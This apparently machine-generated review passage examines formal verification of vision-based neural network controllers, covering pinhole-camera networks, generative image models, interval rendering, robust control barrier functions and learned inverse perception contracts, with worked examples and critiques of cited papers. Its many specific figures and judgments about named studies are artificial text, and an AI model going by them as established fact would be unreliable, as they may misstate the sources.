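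Practical verifiers track only part of how pixels depend on each other, so researchers split the range of states into small cells. With 10 cm cells, even the crude calculation proves an error of at most 10 cm in this example. Splitting is practical for a few state variables but not for hundreds of pixels. Joining the camera model to the network removes the pixels from the inputs.

### A pinhole camera built from network units

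Santa Cruz and Shoukry (*NNLander-VeriF*, 2022) derive the image from the geometry of an ideal pinhole camera. They object that the perception models in earlier work, including the lane-keeping contracts, had been tested only on samples. They model the runway as two parallel lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise. The model has no z, because the aircraft's state determines the whole image.

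Santa Cruz and Shoukry's verifier works on networks of ReLUs, units that return max(a, 0). These networks compute piecewise linear functions, but perspective involves dividing by distance. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, which moves the division out of the network. The network then only has to compute, for each pixel, whether the line crosses one of its four edges. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other, so the test compares signs. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and ReLUs can compute both sides of this equation because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0).

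For each line, the construction needs 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 for the whole image. At LaneNet's resolution of 512 by 256 pixels, it would need almost 9 million per line. The paper states that the network produces the same images as the camera model, but this can't be exactly true, because a ReLU network's output changes continuously and the camera model's pixels jump from 0 to 1.

The controller is a second network, with two layers of 128 units, that turns the image directly into a pitch rate. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s and always points towards the runway, so only its distance, height and pitch change. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the states into 4,096 cubes and build a finite model of which cubes the aircraft can reach from each cube in a tenth of a second. They let the pitch rate in each cube differ by up to μ from its value at the cube's centre, and raise μ until the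 requirement is about to fail, at 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second. The verifier PeregriNN then checks that the two joined networks stay within this generous limit in each cube.

Building and checking the finite model took 2,000 to 7,000 seconds, depending on μ. PeregriNN averaged 76 seconds per cube, so all 4,096 would take three and a half days. The paper shows times for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, and reports that the network is safe.

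This verdict concerns only a narrow requirement, that the aircraft avoid one unsafe region, given as 800 m from the runway, 200 m up and pitched by 57 degrees. The check of the finite model covers the next 20 steps, which is 2 seconds or 50 m of flight. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also give formulas for touching down with a level nose and for landing before the runway ends, but they report no proof of either. They list image noise, wind and larger images as open problems.

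### Other objects in the picture

A real camera also records buildings, roads and trees. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) removes these objects from the images with filters derived from the same camera model. It uses event-based cameras, which record changes in brightness and here produce black-and-white images.

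The method again divides the aircraft's states into small regions. For each region, reachability analysis gives a mask of all pixels that the runway could occupy in any image taken from that region. The software blanks out every pixel outside this mask, then checks whether the remaining lines have a position and angle that some state in the region could produce. The regions that pass form a certified set of possible states. An unverified network estimates the state from the filtered image. The software keeps this estimate if it lies in the certified set and otherwise replaces it with the centre of the set.

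The size of the certified set limits the error whatever the network returns, so the network itself does not need to be verified. Miao and colleagues use a set of possible states in a similar way, but learn it from data.

The filter requires that other objects neither touch the pixels the runway could occupy nor look like a runway. A parallel taxiway could violate the second condition. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that a false match becomes less likely as the target's shape becomes more complicated. This is plausible, but a guarantee for every image requires false matches to be impossible.

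### A generator trained on simulator images

Simple geometric models don't capture skid marks or changing light. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) instead learn the image model from data, for a taxiing task like TaxiNet's. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images.

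The 10,000 training images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and show a 200 m stretch of one runway from the wing of a Cessna 208B. The aircraft is up to 11 m from the centreline and points up to 30 degrees away from it. The control network works on grey images of 8 by 16 pixels. A follow-up study, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), gives the original size as 200 by 360 pixels in colour, so each image is reduced from 216,000 numbers to 128.

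The generator receives the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables between −1 and 1. Training links the latent variables to the remaining variation in the images, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. The first generator had a convolutional design that most verifiers can't handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. Joining this network to the control network gives a function with four inputs.

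They divide the states into 16,384 cells of 17 cm by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. The equations of motion then determine which cells the aircraft can reach next. Following these transitions proves two things about the generated images:

- The aircraft never leaves the 20 m wide runway, unless it starts near the edge and points outwards, where the analysis is inconclusive.
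- An aircraft that starts on the runway and within 10 degrees of its direction reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The 16-second result allows the aircraft to leave the runway briefly. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10 degrees outwards goes about 40 cm off the runway before it turns back. The proof covers the centreline, where the strict lane-keeping contracts leave a gap, because it follows reachable cells and doesn't require the error to shrink at every step. The paper gives no run time.

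Katz and colleagues also narrowed the set Z after a first round of verification. The generator often produced images with artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they cut the range to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. They report that this didn't significantly reduce the generator's coverage of the training images. Leaving out unrealistic images is reasonable, but the final guarantee then depends on a choice made after seeing the results.

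### How close the generated images come

To measure that coverage, Katz and colleagues use the verifier again. For each training image, it finds the closest image the generator can produce. Their recall metric is the share of training images that have a generated image within distance r. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. The metric clearly distinguished the generator used in the proof from a poorer one that missed large parts of the centreline dashes.

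The recall curve is a good way to compare generators, but it leaves a gap in the proof. A generator with four inputs can fill at most a four-dimensional surface in the 128-dimensional space of images. Almost every simulator image lies slightly off that surface, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it. Verifying the controller on every image within a distance r of a generated one would fix this, and the recall curve would show how large r has to be. Katz and colleagues list combining the generator with image noise as future work.

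The distances also come from the training images, which are all from X-Plane. The comparison of renderers in *LARD 2.0* gives reason to doubt that these distances hold for other images.

Later papers disagree about whether the generator needs latent variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops them because, it argues, they introduce spurious variation. Each state then produces exactly one image. The paper tests this method on a braking system in the CARLA driving simulator and on three standard control exercises, including the mountain car. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) objects that such a model is easier to verify but leaves no variation to bound. The objection is right for any vehicle that drives outdoors, since a single image can't represent the same stretch of road at noon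 and at dusk. The generator doesn't need latent variables when the position determines the whole image, as in the mountain car with a fixed blur.

The 2026 paper also cites evidence that failures found in learned models of this kind also occur in the real world. This supports using the models to search for failures, but a safety proof requires the converse, that every real failure also occurs in the model.

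### Signs and markings of known shape

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the pinhole approach to black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels. Its camera model draws any flat object made of polygons, such as a traffic sign or runway markings, from any position and angle. A pixel belongs to a polygon if it lies on the same side of every edge. For the runway markings, which consist of 19 polygons, the largest layer of the resulting network has 47 million units.

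They don't pass this huge network to a verifier. Instead, they use the camera model to train a pose estimator with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, test it on a dense grid of poses, and bound what can happen between the grid points. For a true pose ξ with image I, take the nearest grid pose ξ′ with image I′. If η is the grid step, ε the largest error on the grid and L the most that the estimate can change per unit of change in the image, then

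error at ξ ≤ L·‖I − I′‖ + ε + η

This limits how much the estimate can change between neighbouring states, which the sampled contracts do not do. The paper obtains L from the network's weights, which training keeps small. It then replaces ‖I − I′‖ with the grid step times a similar constant for the camera, which it sets to 1. The table compares the resulting bounds with the largest error of an estimator that ignores the image and always returns the centre of the pose region.

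| | Slow-vehicle sign | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the object | 36 by 41 cm | 30 by 10 cm (scale model) |
| Distance from the camera | 0.35 to 1.5 m | 1.2 to 4 m |
| Poses on the grid | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Certified bound | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
| Always returning the centre | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

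For the sign, the certified bound is about half the error of the constant answer. For the runway markings, the bound exceeds that error in both position and angle, so it gives a controller less information than the limits of the region do. The estimator's error on typical images is much smaller than the bound, with a median of 128 mm. Almost all of the bound comes from the estimator's poor result at the worst pose on the grid, and extending the bound to the poses in between adds only 70 mm.

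The camera constant is a weak point in the proof. When the camera moves slightly, a black-and-white pixel either stays the same or flips completely, so no finite constant can limit the change in the image per unit of movement. Even over a full grid step, the assumed constant of 1 is too small. At a distance of 1 m, moving the camera 50 mm sideways shifts the sign by 27 pixels. If the sign appears as a solid shape, about 10,000 pixels change, and the distance between the two images is about 100, which exceeds the assumed limit of 50.

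In this example, the correction adds only 8 mm to the sign's bound, but other poses could need more. A direct bound on how many pixels can flip within one grid step would repair the proof. The paper's separate theorem about detecting the object is harder to repair, because it uses the constant to conclude that neighbouring poses give identical images. Repeating that argument from neighbour to neighbour would imply that all poses give identical images.

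Drawing one image takes 3.5 milliseconds for the sign and 31 milliseconds for the markings, so drawing the grid images one at a time takes about an hour and a half for the sign and two days for the markings. This work happens before deployment, and the finished estimator runs in a few milliseconds.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) uses reachability analysis to return a set of poses instead of a single estimate with an error bound. In a simulated landing with 200-by-200-pixel images, the set contained the true pose in all 100 random tests. The sets were smaller when the camera was close to the runway, because a distant runway looks similar from many poses. A correct proof already guarantees that the set contains the true pose for any image that fits the model, so these tests mainly check the software.

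### Ranges of colour in a rendered scene

*Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, handles three-dimensional scenes built from triangles, which can be much more detailed than two lines or a flat sign. For a range of camera positions, the method computes an interval image, which gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel's colour can take. It computes an interval image for each triangle, then merges them using the triangles' distances from the camera.

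*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), also from Mitra's group, does the same for Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a large collection of soft, coloured blobs that software can learn from photographs. To draw a pixel, a renderer projects each blob onto the image, computes how strongly it covers the pixel, and blends the colours from front to back. Li and colleagues bound each of these steps with linear functions, using CROWN, the tool that also checked the 2025 landing contract.

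Blending is the hardest step to bound. If the camera may move, any of several blobs could be in front, and a bound that allows all of them to be in front at once can make the pixel unrealistically white. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula to compare blobs in pairs instead of sorting them. Their program handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs and is 2 to 14 times faster than the earlier method for triangles, which allows the camera to move but not to turn. Its memory use grows with the square of the size of the image tile it processes at once.

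To prove a perception bound from an abstract image, a verifier still has to bound the network's output over all the images it contains. Treating each pixel separately makes this harder. If the edge of a runway can move across 20 pixels, each of them may be dark or bright, so the interval image also contains pictures with no edge or several edges. The network can't locate the runway in those, so its error bound becomes very wide. Smaller ranges of camera positions reduce the problem, as smaller cells do in the two-pixel camera example. The linear constraints that Li and colleagues use can also preserve some of the connection between pixels.

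### Whether real images belong to the modelled set

A proof that uses an exact image model depends on a condition about real images rather than on which states were sampled. The evidence for that condition varies greatly.

| Method | Covered without sampling | Condition on real images | Evidence for the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinhole network, 2022 | All poses in each verified cube | Two clean lines on an empty background | None reported |
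| Landing filter, 2023 | All runway images from each region | Other objects stay off the runway's pixels and don't resemble a runway | An experiment with event-based cameras |
| Trained generator, 2021 | 16,384 cells and all latent values up to ±0.8 | The generator can produce the image exactly | Distances to its own training images |
| Geometric model, 2026 | Poses between the grid points | At most a set number of pixels differ from the model | Comparison with real images of the sign; 1,320 frames of the markings |

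The geometric model has the most direct evidence. Santa Cruz and colleagues photographed the slow-vehicle sign with an event-based camera and measured its true pose with a Vicon motion-capture system. The sign's corners in the modelled images were within about 3 pixels of their positions in the real images. The sign's bound can tolerate such a difference, since 2,000 wrong pixels would increase it by only about 7 mm. However, the paper doesn't report how many pixels differed in the recordings, which is the number the theorem limits.

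For the runway markings, the researchers recorded 1,320 frames with other objects in view and show estimates for 12. The camera stayed within a region 20 cm high and 20 cm deep. As printed, this region lies outside the one for which the paper certifies the 2,033 mm bound, so the recording doesn't test that bound. The software also averages, thresholds and cleans the frames before the estimator receives them, and the condition applies to the cleaned images.

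Researchers could test the condition more systematically by photographing a real scene from known poses and computing each photograph's distance to the nearest modelled image, as Katz and colleagues did for their training images. This would still be sampling, but the result would concern only the camera and the scene, so engineers could retrain the network or replace the controller and repeat only the computer proof.

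## Controllers designed around a measured perception error

In most of the studies so far, researchers started with a controller and asked how much perception error it could tolerate. Engineers can also measure the error first, then design a controller that is safe for every state the system could be in, given the estimate and its possible error. If the estimate puts a car 0.9 m from the lane centre and the error is at most 0.2 m, the true offset is between 0.7 and 1.1 m, and the controller must choose a command that is safe for that whole range.

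### An error that grows with distance from the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume that a perception system gets worse at a limited rate as the vehicle moves away from the states in its training data. If e(x) is the error in state x and x_d is a training state, then

|e(x) − e(x_d)| ≤ S·|x − x_d| for every x within a distance r of x_d

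If the error on the training images is at most R₀, the error at any other position x is at most R₀ + S·|x − x_d|, where x_d is the nearest training position. With R₀ = 5 cm and S = 0.5, a car 40 cm from the nearest training position may misjudge its position by up to 25 cm.

This bound is useful only if the vehicle stays near the training states, which in turn depends on the errors. For a vehicle with known linear equations of motion, two numbers describe the dependence. D is the farthest the vehicle would get from the training states with perfect perception, for instance because of wind. φ is the largest deviation that perception errors of at most 1 can add over a run of any length. The distance from the training states is then at most D plus φ times the largest error. Combining the two bounds gives

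largest distance ≤ (D + φ·R₀) / (1 − S·φ)

largest error ≤ (S·D + R₀) / (1 − S·φ)

Theorem 4.2 of the paper requires φ ≤ (1 − D/r) / (S + R₀/r), which keeps the largest distance within r. The printed error bound omits the factor S that the paper's proof puts in front of D, so it is too small when S exceeds 1. The proof also assumes that the vehicle stays within r before deriving it, but an induction over time steps fixes this because each state depends only on earlier errors.

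The one-dimensional car from the first section shows how the theorem guides a design. The training images come from the lane centre, where the car also starts. R₀ is 5 cm and r is 1 m. Wind pushes the car by up to 10 cm per step. A constant perception error eventually shifts the car by the same amount, so φ is 1.

| S | Share of the estimated offset corrected per step | D | Largest offset | Largest error |
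|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half | 20 cm | 50 cm | 30 cm |
| 0.8 | half | 20 cm | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 0.8 | all | 10 cm | 75 cm | 65 cm |

In the second row, the formula gives an offset of 125 cm, but the assumption about S covers only 1 m. Correcting the whole estimated offset at each step reduces the effect of the wind and restores the guarantee. Dean and colleagues solve the general version of this problem by searching over all linear controllers, with the condition on φ as a constraint.

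The paper shows that the condition cannot be relaxed for some systems, including the toy car. With S = 1, the assumption allows a camera that always reports an offset of zero, in which case the car would never steer.

To estimate S, Dean and colleagues collect further images around each training state and take the steepest growth in error they observe. A grid with a spacing of a tenth of r needs 100 images per training state in two dimensions and 10,000 in four. The true S may still be larger, so they add a margin that depends on L, a limit on how fast the error can change between any two neighbouring states. A valid L would already be a valid S, so dense sampling can only tighten a limit that is already known. The paper doesn't derive L for its perception systems.

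The tests in the CARLA driving simulator use two perception systems, a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a program that matches each image against about 200 reference images. Over 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed near the training path. Standard controllers drifted away from it until perception failed. Plots of the error on test images, which were not used for training, are consistent with a bounded growth rate. But the text gives no value for S and reports no separate test of the estimated bound.

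Dean and colleagues concede that failures in image matching may violate the smoothness assumption. They also warn that a worst case is much harder to estimate from samples than an average.

### A safety margin in the barrier condition

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the approach to nonlinear vehicles. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The vehicle stays safe if h never falls too quickly:

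dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h may decrease while the vehicle is well inside the set but not when it is at the edge. For the vehicles in the paper, dh/dt has the form a(x) + b(x)·u, where u is the command. A program can therefore replace any desired command with the nearest one that satisfies the condition.

If the estimate x̂ may be wrong by up to ε, the condition needs a margin:

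a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − ε·(L_a + L_α + L_b·|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The three constants bound how fast a(x), α(h(x)) and b(x) change with the state. The last term penalises strong commands, because their effect is uncertain when the state is uncertain. By Theorem 2, the true state stays in the safe set if the command satisfies this condition at every estimate and does not change too abruptly.

Suppose a car must stay less than 1.2 m to the left of the centre, its command u is its sideways speed to the left, and α(h) is h per second. With perfect perception, the condition is u ≤ 1.2 − d. With an error of up to 20 cm, the controller treats the car as 20 cm further out than it appears, so the condition becomes u ≤ 1.0 − d̂. A car that appears to be 1.1 m out must then move inwards at 10 cm/s or more. If the true error is 25 cm when the car is at the 1.2 m limit, the car appears to be at 0.95 m, and the condition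 still allows it to move outwards at 5 cm/s.

For ε, the paper proposes a formula based on the density of the training data:

error ≤ L·γ + σ / √n

Here n is the number of training states within a distance γ, L limits how much error the state-to-image relationship can introduce within that distance, and σ reflects noise in the recorded states. Since the barrier condition also determines how much error is tolerable at each state, engineers can use the formula to see where they need denser data.

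The formula adapts a result from *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) for a method that averages over similar training images. Dean and colleagues use a form of the result that holds with high probability for one fixed image, and they call extending it to a whole range of images "nontrivial".

The experiment simply sets the error bound ε to 0.2. A fixed virtual camera watches a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, and a regression model trained on 800 images estimates its position and pitch angle. The Segway left the safe set with the standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. The largest errors in the two runs were 0.183 and 0.201, so one run slightly exceeded the bound. If the caption lists the standard filter's error first, that was the run with the robust filter.

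The paper also plots errors on a validation set. The model's settings were chosen to minimise the average error on a random split of the data, so the plot isn't an independent check if it uses the same split. The paper doesn't prove that the strict filter's commands change smoothly enough for Theorem 2. It proves this only for a relaxed filter, which may violate the safety condition at a penalty.

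*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* later combined the method with backup sets, a technique for constructing sets that a controller can keep the vehicle inside. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) uses a robust barrier function in its estimation and control software. Both approaches still require a valid error bound.

### Learning the set that contains the truth

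*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, by Sun, Yang and Mitra, lets the margin vary between estimates instead of using a single ε for all of them. An inverse contract maps an estimate and the vehicle's own state to a set that should contain the true value, whereas an ordinary perception contract maps a true state to the permitted estimates.

In the quadcopter experiment described earlier, the unknown value is the position of the landing pad. A small neural network returns the centre and shape of an ellipsoid around the likely position. Its training penalises ellipsoids that don't contain the true position. It also penalises large ones, since an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the true position. The training data are 5,000 measurements from flights along planned paths at various speeds.

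The paper's Theorem 1 bounds the probability that the ellipsoid misses the truth. For N independent samples, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2Nε²),

miss rate ≤ average training loss + 12·(G/a)·√(p/N) + ε

Here ε is a freely chosen gap, p is the number of parameters in the network, G limits how fast the network's result can change with those parameters, and a is a setting of the loss function. The last two layers alone have 9,868 parameters, so the middle term is at least 16.9·G/a. The paper reports neither G nor a. If their ratio were 1, reducing this term to 1% would take about 14 billion samples. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for this network, and it wouldn't even if measurements along one flight path were independent, which they aren't.

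The separate flight test is better evidence. Sun and colleagues flew the quadcopter by hand, collected about 300 new measurements and report that the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of cases. This percentage can't come from 300 measurements, because a single miss would be 0.33%. One miss in 526 measurements would give 0.19%, and the true miss rate could then be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence if the measurements were independent. A conformal adjustment on such held-out data would give a much tighter guarantee than Theorem 1.

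The landing program uses the ellipsoid to decide whether a measurement is precise enough for landing. The quadcopter has to switch off its motors inside a box at the pad, 10 cm wide, 10 cm deep and 5 cm high. If the ellipsoid fits in a box of that size, the quadcopter lands. Otherwise it flies towards the ellipsoid, stops at its surface and measures again. Whenever the ellipsoid contains the true position, the motors stop inside the box.

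All ten landings with the learned contract succeeded, while a baseline that trusted its first measurement failed in nine of ten. This shows that rejecting the first measurement helps a great deal, but a fixed rule to hover and measure twice might have worked as well. Ten successes are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

The miss rate is also an average over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only on those with small ellipsoids. If 5% of measurements had small ellipsoids and all the misses were among them, an overall miss rate of 0.19% would mean a rate of 3.8% among the measurements used for landing. Measuring the rate separately for those measurements would show whether it is higher than the average.

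### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The driving correction by Miao and colleagues, described earlier, also works back from an estimate to possible states. For a contract M, the preimage of an estimate y is the set of states in which the contract permits that estimate:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

If the observer conforms to M, this set contains the true state. Miao and colleagues get a list of possible states by repeatedly querying their Bayesian neural network while the vehicle drives, rather than computing the set from an existing contract. The program discards the states outside the invariant R, picks the riskiest of the rest and gives the controller the values that a perfect observer would return in that state.

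The risk of a state depends on its distance from the unsafe limits in heading, lane offset and gap to the vehicle ahead. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in this risk measure by trial so that any command that keeps a state inside R also keeps every less risky state inside R, as their safety theorem requires. Given this condition and full conformance, the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's command keeps the chosen state in R, so it also keeps the true state in R.

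The condition is plausible for the gap to the vehicle ahead, since braking that prevents a collision at 10 m also prevents one at 20 m. No choice of weights can satisfy it for lane keeping. A car at the left edge of the lane has to steer right and a car at the right edge has to steer left, so each edge has safe commands that are unsafe at the other.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the invariant allows offsets up to 1.2 m and the possible offsets are 1.2 m to the left and 1.1 m to the right. The rule selects the left position and moves the car 0.6 m to the right. If the car was actually on the right, it ends up 1.7 m from the centre. Not moving would have been safe in both cases. This failure occurs only when the set of possible states is very wide, not when it is narrow and on one side of the lane. A car facing two hazards is more exposed to this kind of failure, because a command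 chosen for a small gap to the vehicle ahead may brake the car without correcting a dangerous heading.

The theorem therefore remains true, but it doesn't show that this lane-keeping system is safe, even with perfect conformance. A sound alternative is to choose a command that is safe for every state in the set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues start from this condition but, because it is hard to compute, replace it with their margin.

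A smaller problem is that the theorem requires a set that contains the true state, and a finite list of sampled states will almost never contain it exactly. The range that the samples span could serve instead, and the paper's plots show such a range.

In the simulations, the share of unsafe runs that the correction recovered depended strongly on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe runs recovered |
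|---|---|
| Simplified kinematic controller | 15 of 15 |
| Modified Stanley controller | 12 of 15 |
| Modified pure pursuit controller | 6 of 15 |

All three ran on the same roads and in the same weather, with the same perception software. Miao and colleagues found misses in the logs of the 12 failed runs, but those misses may not have caused all the failures. The inferred set also missed the true value in 8.8% of the test data, which came from scenarios not used in training, so many of the successful runs probably contained misses too.

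The training data may explain part of the difference. They come from three hours of driving with a safe controller, which would rarely bring the car close to the edge of its lane. A controller less tolerant of error could take the car into states that the data barely cover.

With the correction, the 33 recovered runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception, and at most 5.2% longer.

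### Familiar estimates from unfamiliar images

A controller that acts on a set of possible states can compensate for perception errors that appear in the data used to build the set. Suppose that in that data, every estimate of "20 cm left" came from a car between 0 and 40 cm left of the centre. The controller can then choose a command that is safe for that whole range.

Now suppose that snow covers a lane marking and the network returns the same 20 cm for a car 1.1 m to the left. The controller looks up the same range and chooses a command that is safe for every position in it, but the car is outside that range. Widening the range to 1.1 m would help if the engineers knew about this error. If they widened it for every conceivable failure, it would cover the whole road, and no useful command would be safe everywhere in it.

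The smoothness bound has the same limitation. Dean, Matni and colleagues measure distance between states rather than images, so a car at a training position counts as being at distance zero even in weather that no training image shows. S limits how much the error changes with position, but not with weather such as snow.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of one such change by increasing the camera's buffer, which makes images arrive later. At 60 images per second, each additional image in the buffer adds about 17 milliseconds of delay. They did not change the ellipsoid network, the pad, the marker or the room. The miss rate rose from 0.19% with a buffer of one image to 0.93%, 2.05%, 4.07% and 11.05% with buffers of two, three, four and five images.

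The image may reveal that an estimate is unreliable even when the estimate alone does not. In the theory of Dean, Taylor and colleagues, ε may depend on the image, and the regression result they adapt applies only if at least one training image is sufficiently similar. A controller could therefore count similar training images and reject the estimate if there are none. Their experiment didn't test this, because it used the same ε for every image. The vehicle would then need a manoeuvre that is safe without the camera. A quadcopter with a motion-capture system can hover and measure again, but a car in a bend has to keep steering while it brakes.
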